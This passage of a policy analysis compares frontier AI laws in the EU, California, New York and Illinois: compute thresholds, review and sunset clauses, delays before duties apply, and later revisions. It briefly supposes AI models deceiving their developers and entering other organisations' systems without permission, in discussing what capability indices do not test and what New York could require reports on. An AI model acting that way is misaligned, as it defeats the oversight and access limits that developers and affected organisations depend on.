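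Progress may be less even than one index suggests. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The freelance projects are closer to everyday work than most benchmarks, but each still comes with a brief and a human result for comparison.

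None of these figures measures risk, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% does not show how much more likely a catastrophe has become. An agent that can produce a good animation or floor plan may be no better at growing a virus, and the index does not test whether a model deceives its developer or whether its safeguards work. The rise also means that users lose more when a model is delayed, because one that can do two-fifths of these projects is worth much more to them than one that can do a fortieth. To learn whether the danger has grown as fast as the usefulness, lawmakers would need the results of tests on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and most of those results come from the developers.

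## Start dates, review clauses and revision

By December 2026, the early laws had shown at least two faults. The American threshold of 10^26 operations did not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and California's definition of a critical safety incident did not, in a state official's view, cover the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers who write rules ahead of the evidence will make mistakes like these, so a good early law should let someone correct it quickly.

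### Moving the threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new statute. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires it to amend the figure by delegated act when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a regulation that the Commission writes under a power given to it by the European Parliament and the Council. They then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. If both confirm earlier that they won't object, the new figure can apply within weeks.

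That speed leaves developers less certain about their duties. Suppose a company starts training a model in January that will take 8 × 10^24 operations, below the present threshold of 10^25. In March the Commission adopts an act lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24, and the act takes effect in June. The company may then have two weeks to notify the Commission and another four to finish a safety framework, neither of which it had planned for. A transition period would help, but Article 51 does not require one.

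The Commission could also use this power to loosen the rules. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are arguably a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is arguably a reason to raise it if the law is meant only for the leading companies, because more companies can then reach 10^25. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission linked systemic risk mainly to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", which favours raising the threshold as the frontier advances. But a higher threshold would release older models from the systemic-risk duties even though they are no less dangerous than before.

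The Parliament and the Council keep some control over the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, restates the terms. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless either institution objects at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke it at any time. The defaults still favour the Commission, because under the EU treaties the Parliament can block a delegated act only with a majority of all its members, not just those who vote.

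### Scheduled reviews

California gave its officials much less power. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the state's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, with more due every year after that.

If the department recommended a lower threshold in January 2027, the legislature would normally pass a bill by September, and it would take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. The EU could make the same change in a quarter of the time. But a Californian developer would see the change coming a year ahead, and elected legislators would have voted for it.

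The department also has to weigh conflicting criteria. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify, and a capability test is hard to apply before training starts.

A bigger weakness is that the review covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It omits the definition of a critical safety incident, even though real events have tested that definition hardest. Governor Newsom had to ask for advice on it separately, by executive order.

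Under the Illinois statute, the state's emergency management agency must report every year and can recommend updates to any part of the Act. But the first report isn't due until January 2029, two years after the law takes effect.

The EU's reviews of its rules on models are slower still. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission checks the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, but it does not have to report on the Act as a whole until August 2029, four years after the duties on models began. It must evaluate the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028. It must also propose amendments whenever they are necessary, so it does not have to wait for these dates.

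### Letting officials fill in the detail

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including, as quoted by Cooley, "additional reporting or publication requirements". New York could therefore address the gap in incident reporting faster than the other two states. The office probably could not change the statute's definition of an incident, but it could ask for a separate report on near misses, or on any model that enters another organisation's systems without permission. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers' fees fund the office, which must publish an annual report on AI safety.

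The power to write rules is broad enough to worry developers, because a company that has read the whole statute still doesn't know what its duties will be in 2028. A future governor could appoint officials who add burdensome reporting requirements or who never write a rule at all. Courts can strike down rules that go beyond the statute, but they seldom make an agency use a power it doesn't want to use.

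**The EU's Code of Practice** is easier to update than the Act because no legislature has to vote on it. The Omnibus made updates easier still by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. EU lawmakers reasoned that codes have only "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking account of member states' views, and publishes the result.

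The Code has already filled at least one gap in the Act by requiring its signatories to report cyberattacks. But if the drafters tighten the Code, a company can refuse to sign the new version, as Meta refused to sign the first. Drafters who want to keep its current signatories will therefore be tempted to change little. Most of the people who work on the text will also be unelected experts and officials.

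California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's, which would spare them from reporting the same event twice. But the federal rules don't have to require any report to California, so the state might not learn of incidents at companies based there. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports when they file them.

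Guidance is also easy to withdraw. A federal agency could quickly weaken a guidance document that California's office had designated. The office would then have to revoke its designation, presumably after some delay, and developers could lawfully follow the weaker version until it did.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The AI Act and the Californian and Illinois laws have no such clause. The closest provision is the five-year limit on the Commission's delegated powers, but those powers continue if nobody acts. Illinois lawmakers do use sunset clauses elsewhere. The Illinois AI law reprints part of the state's freedom of information law, in which an exemption for licence-plate camera data expires in July 2028.

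Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse seems to favour sunset clauses. If nobody is using the transparency reports by 2030, an expiry date would force a vote on whether to keep requiring them, whereas a useless law without one can survive for decades because repealing it is nobody's priority. But a sunset clause makes things easier for a law's opponents, who only have to prevent a vote. The US Congress has struggled to pass any frontier AI law, and it could easily let a good one lapse. An employee deciding whether to report a danger also needs to know that legal protection will still exist when the case reaches court. An expiry date would suit these laws' compute threshold better than their duties, because a state agency could have a standing instruction to set a new number if the old one lapsed.

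### From proposal to enforceable duty

The first column below measures the delay before lawmakers agreed on a rule, which may be long only because they argued for a long time. The second measures the delay between that agreement and the date companies had to follow the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the Illinois bill's filing date as 24 January 2025.

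| Rule | From proposal to enforceable duty | From final approval to enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fines on model providers | 63 months (April 2021 to August 2026) | 24 months, counted from the Act's entry into force |
| California SB 53 | 12 months (January 2025 to January 2026) | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | About 22 months (March 2025 to January 2027) | 12 months |
| Illinois audits | 35 months (January 2025 to January 2028) | 18 months |
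| SAFE AI Act draft, most measures | Not yet known | 18 months |

The figure of 63 months slightly overstates the EU's delay, because the 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. The EU took just over three years to get from the Parliament's vote on foundation models in June 2023 to fines. The 12 months for SB 53 understates California's delay, because Senator Wiener had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. California took nearly two years to get from that first attempt to a law in force.

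AI developers move faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, in September 2026. It now releases smaller upgrades much more often. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks later, and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after that. At this pace, OpenAI would release about eight models between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of the audits it requires.

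That doesn't make the audits obsolete, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework for any model. A long wait is more harmful if no other rules apply in the meantime. Large developers already have to follow a published framework in California while they wait for the Illinois audits. The SAFE draft would leave stronger state laws in force during its 18-month wait, but no state yet has the powers it would give federal officials, such as limiting the pace of development.

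The right delay also depends on how much companies and officials have to set up first. SB 53 could start three months after Newsom signed it because the large developers already published frameworks. Illinois requires audits, and few firms can audit a frontier developer, so its 18-month delay is easier to defend.

According to Arendt's *AI Act*, the two extra years that the EU gave older models for their training summaries also apply to the other model duties. Most of those models will be out of date by August 2027, so the public may not get their documentation until developers are retiring them.

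### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

Law firms disagree about when the duties in Illinois's frontier AI law take effect. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before Governor Pritzker signed the bill, puts the transparency reports in 2028 along with the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists "disclosure" under 2027 and the framework and audits under 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine adds the whistleblower duties to the 2027 group. The firms also disagree about the signing date, which Morrison Foerster gives as 6 July and Latham & Watkins as 7 July.

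The Act's last section brings the whole Act into force on 1 January 2027. Only two duties, the safety framework and the yearly audit, have a later start date, 1 January 2028. Everything else therefore starts in 2027, including transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk, the ban on false statements, the protection of employees, and the statement in which large developers identify themselves and their owners.

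McDermott's reading of the text is wrong, but there is a mismatch in the start dates behind it. From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments carried out under its safety framework, but it does not require the framework itself until 2028. In practice, companies will summarise the assessments they already carry out under their Californian frameworks. If a large developer had no framework, it would have to publish only the basic facts about its model for the first year.

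### What haste cost

The EU published the final text of its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the 2 May deadline in Article 56 of the AI Act and 23 days before the duties began. The Commission's guidelines on which models were covered also appeared only that month, as Technology's Legal Edge reported, and the Commission confirmed that the Code was adequate only on 1 August, the day before the duties began. A company that waited for the final text had 16 working days to prepare, fewer than the 20 that the Code suggests for most safety evaluations.

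The damage was probably small, because many of the companies had seen earlier drafts and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. The gap between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement gave the EU room to be late, which is a good reason to include such a gap in an early law.

New York rewrote its act 98 days after Governor Hochul signed it. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed on condition that the legislature pass agreed changes, a common practice in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) says California's text replaced much of the original.

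The rewrite changed more than unclear wording. The original act defined a large developer by its spending on computing, more than $5 million on one model and $100 million in total, and the new version uses revenue instead. The legislature also deleted a section that protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns, and it added the transparency report. These changes came from a negotiation that the governor and the legislature could have finished before she signed, not from experience with the law, which nobody had yet enforced.

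The AI Omnibus is the largest revision so far. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Companies could not be certain of the first postponement until days before the original deadline. Those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than competitors that correctly bet on a delay, so the next deadline will be a little less credible.

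EU lawmakers had worked longest on the rules that were delayed, so haste does not seem to be the cause. The high-risk rules were in the original proposal of April 2021, while lawmakers added the model duties late and settled them in a rush at the end of 2023. The model duties still kept their dates, as Christoph had expected while the Omnibus was under negotiation. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the lack of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The model duties need neither, since one office in Brussels enforces them and companies can rely on the Code until a standard exists. An early rule seems more likely to start on time if it depends on few institutions that do not exist yet.

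The European Commission sees the revision as a sign that the method works. It argued in its proposal that a "progressive roll-out" lets it build on experience with the first rules before the later ones apply. This argument has some merit. Officials noticed that the standards would be late, and the legislature changed the date in about eight months, before companies had to follow a rule without an agreed way to comply. The same law added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, so the EU can also tighten its rules quickly.

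Lawmakers have so far been quicker to ease the rules on frontier models than to tighten them. New York dropped its audit requirement and its ban on unreasonably risky releases within 98 days, with no evidence that either had failed. California has had good evidence since the summer of 2026 that its definition of an incident is too narrow, but had not changed it by December.
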